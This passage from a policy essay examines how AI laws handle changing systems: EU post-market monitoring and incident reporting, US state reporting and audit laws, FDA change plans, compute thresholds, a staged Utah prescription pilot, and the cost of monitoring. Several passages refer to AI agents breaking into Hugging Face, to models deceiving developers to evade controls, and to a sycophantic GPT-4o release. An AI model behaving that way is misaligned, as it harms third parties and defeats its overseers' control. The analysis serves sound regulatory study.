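The rule on substantial modification deals with changes to a system, but it works only when somebody knows about them. Article 72 of the Act therefore requires developers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Good monitoring could also reveal that a system has become less accurate because its surroundings changed, even though nobody modified it.

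Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers do not have to report near misses. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the duty's aims. But the time limit for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so it can shorten the response delay more easily than the detection delay.

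Both duties have had little effect so far. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, but it covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The duties to monitor and report therefore seem to have almost nothing to apply to until those dates.

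The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply. This lets each developer design monitoring that suits its product, but results from different companies may be harder to compare.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same "type and model", which again raises Ferrario's question about sameness. It gives companies a reason not to improve an old system if the improvement would end its exemption. An agent whose stored memories had greatly changed its behaviour might keep the exemption if the authorities decided that its design was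 still the same.

The EU did not postpone a separate duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus also lets the AI Office demand access, inspect premises and order the company to keep documents. Those powers address cases where the developer knows about a danger and the regulator does not, which is the weaker version of the claim about foresight.

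### Deadlines and audits in American states

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act originally defined an incident by very large losses, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but its final version adopts California's definition. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

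| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Applies, and the AI Office can enforce it |
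| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under California's definition, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The other kinds of reportable event involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because nobody was injured and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

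A shorter deadline would have made only a modest difference in that case. A 72-hour limit starting when OpenAI realised what its agents had done would have expired about ten days after the break-in. A duty to report the earlier message boards as near misses could have brought in outsiders several weeks sooner.

Illinois will require audits as well as reports. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors who can examine internal records may learn of dangers that a company has not disclosed, so audits also address the gap between what developers and regulators know.

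Annual audits are too infrequent to check each version of a product. An auditor who arrived months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o would have found a different model, but could still have discovered that the company had no test for sycophancy. Audits work better for a changing system when they examine how the company makes and checks changes.

### Change plans agreed in advance

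In 2022 Congress authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to a medical device in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

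Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a test set and does not become noticeably worse for any age group. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to apply again.

Such a plan addresses the claim about change by turning some changes into predicted ones. It resembles the AI Act's exemption for planned modifications, and it removes part of the incentive to leave a faulty product alone. However, the company has to know in advance what it will want to change and which tests would reveal a problem, which is reasonable to expect for stroke software. A chatbot developer could describe its next round of training, but it could hardly list the new tools that other companies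 will connect to the chatbot or set a pass mark for every task. The agreed test set may also stop representing the hospital's patients if they change.

### Thresholds that count only training

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra precautions, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers.

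A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the EU's threshold. Suppose it trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. If one of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed helped as much as a fivefold increase in training, the model might do some tasks as well as one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. Its official total would barely change, because fine-tuning uses little computing power and letting a model make many attempts at a problem adds no training.

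Other companies that improve a model may also escape the rules. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission suggested treating a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. California's threshold counts the computing power a developer later uses for fine-tuning, but not the computing power used to answer requests.

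Thresholds still have some value because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a single number is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities equivalent. Ansari accepts training thresholds as a first screen but objects to relying on them alone.

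Ansari's alternative is to govern how people use models as well as how companies train them. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to do this. Six would monitor use, for example by recording how much reasoning a model does for each request or tracing requests to an identified customer. Seven would help outsiders check these records, for example by having secure hardware confirm which model produced an answer. The other seven would restrict use, for example by requiring permission before an agent takes certain actions or shutting down a running system. These tools address change directly because they apply to the system in its current form. The records could also help people recognise harm sooner.

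At least one major company already uses the basic technology behind 15 of the 20 tools commercially. A regulator could not assume those tools are ready to use, since the rating does not cover whether their records are complete or hard to falsify. None of the 20 would be adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the model itself. People who fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it, and tools that depend on a large provider do not cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. Ansari assigned them, and a second person who independently rated seven of the tools agreed on five.

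### Staged release in Utah

A regulator can also allow a system into use gradually, reducing supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

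Staging responds to poor foresight by treating early use as part of the testing. How well it works depends on how common an error is. The table gives the chance that the physician would see at least one case, assuming errors occur at random and she always recognises them.

| How often the error occurs | Within 100 patients | Within 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
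| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The scheme should therefore catch common mistakes that a doctor can see in the patient's record, such as a drug that is unsuitable in pregnancy. It would probably miss rare mistakes, and it would miss those that the doctor and the AI both make, for example if a photograph makes another skin disease look like acne. After approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row, the doctor may also check the next ten less carefully.

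Checking prescriptions does not show what happens to patients afterwards. A severe skin reaction might begin two weeks after the physician approved the cream, and a patient who got no better might simply stop using it. To learn about either, Nolla would have to contact patients later or make it easy for them to report problems.

After the 500th patient, only the weekly sample would reveal a change in the system. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and an update makes 2 per cent of them wrong. If the physician checks 20 a week, she has about a one in three chance of seeing an error each week. On average, she would take three weeks to find the first one, and by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Going back to the first stage after every major update would reduce that number but make updates slower and more expensive.

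The short list of treatments may protect patients more than the stages do, because it limits the damage the AI can cause even if nobody understands the fault. White and Lidskog recommend this kind of limit for unknown dangers. Such a limit would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the 501st user may ask for something that none of the first 500 did.

### Evidence from medical AI

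Medicine has more experience with AI under safety regulation than most fields, but monitoring there is still weak. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Some companies may monitor their tools without having included a plan, and others may not follow the plan they have, but the figure still suggests that few developers treated surveillance as a normal part of getting a product approved.

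Dolin and colleagues explain that such tools can get worse without any update, for example because a hospital buys new scanners, its patients grow older, or doctors change how they diagnose a disease. Clinicians often check performance only occasionally and by hand, and they usually look at averages. If a tool's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent for a tenth of patients and stays the same for everyone else, the average falls by only two percentage points.

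They propose formal statistical tests instead. A hospital would first decide how large a fall in performance it could tolerate, written as τ, and then ask whether the data show a larger one:

performance at release − performance now > τ

Suppose a tool was right 90 per cent of the time at release and the hospital tolerates a fall of two points. If accuracy has fallen to 85 per cent, the hospital needs about 775 cases with a confirmed diagnosis to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the fall exceeds its limit, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The same test on a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would require about 7,750 cases in all. Confirmed diagnoses are often late, expensive or missing, so a small hospital might wait years. Pooling data from several hospitals would be quicker if their copies of the tool were similar enough to count as one system.

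Dolin and colleagues deal only with tools that predict outcomes, such as a patient's risk of a disease, and leave out language models. A later diagnosis can show whether a prediction was right, but there may be no comparable way to check a chatbot's advice to an anxious patient. Monitoring general-purpose AI is likely to be even harder.

The newer AI laws have produced little public evidence so far. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents it reviews. National officials on the European AI Board met on 17 September 2026 with enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on their agenda, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. The agenda does not show how many companies have reported incidents or what anyone did about them.

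### Cost, privacy and unread reports

Companies object to the cost of these duties. The Commission estimates it at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for some high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Split among twelve hospitals, that would be roughly €2,000 to €3,400 each, which is small compared with the cost of a serious medical error. But a company that made four substantial modifications a year could pay more than €160,000 at the upper estimate, if each new assessment cost as much as the first. That might lead a start-up to stop improving its product, though a large developer would hardly notice the expense.

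Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave the EU more time without fixing this. Supporters of the Act can reply that plans agreed in advance let companies avoid many repeat assessments, and that companies should be checking their own updates anyway. This reply works best for products with a narrow purpose, because companies can write such plans for them.

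Monitoring also means that companies record what people do with AI, including what they confide to it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since researchers have shown how to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Companies can reduce the risk by deleting records quickly. Ansari notes that OpenAI by default deletes the logs it uses to detect abuse of its developer platform after 30 days, and that some customers can arrange for it to keep none. But 30 days of records would be of little use for studying a dependence that grew over six months. A company could keep only weekly totals of how long each person uses the AI, and researchers could ask volunteers to share their conversations.

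Another objection is that companies will produce reports nobody reads. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten. A monitor that caught nine of the ten, and wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000, would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, more than 99 per cent of them false. Staff who learn to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one. Even when staff do read a report, that is not always enough. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and advised that the test could continue.

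Regulators can reduce the number of reports they handle by asking only for serious incidents, as the EU does, but they then miss reports of near misses that might have warned them earlier. They could instead collect near misses in a short standard form, have software group similar ones, and give investigators the largest or fastest-growing groups, though this requires skilled staff. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

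Experts on European AI policy also tend to worry more about how governments carry out the rules than about their wording. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 of them in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. They found broad agreement that enforcement and implementation would matter more than technical detail or scope in keeping AI rules useful as the technology changed. Very few of the 29 came from industry, so companies might have answered differently. Delays in producing technical standards have since supported the experts' view. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards showing developers how to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard.
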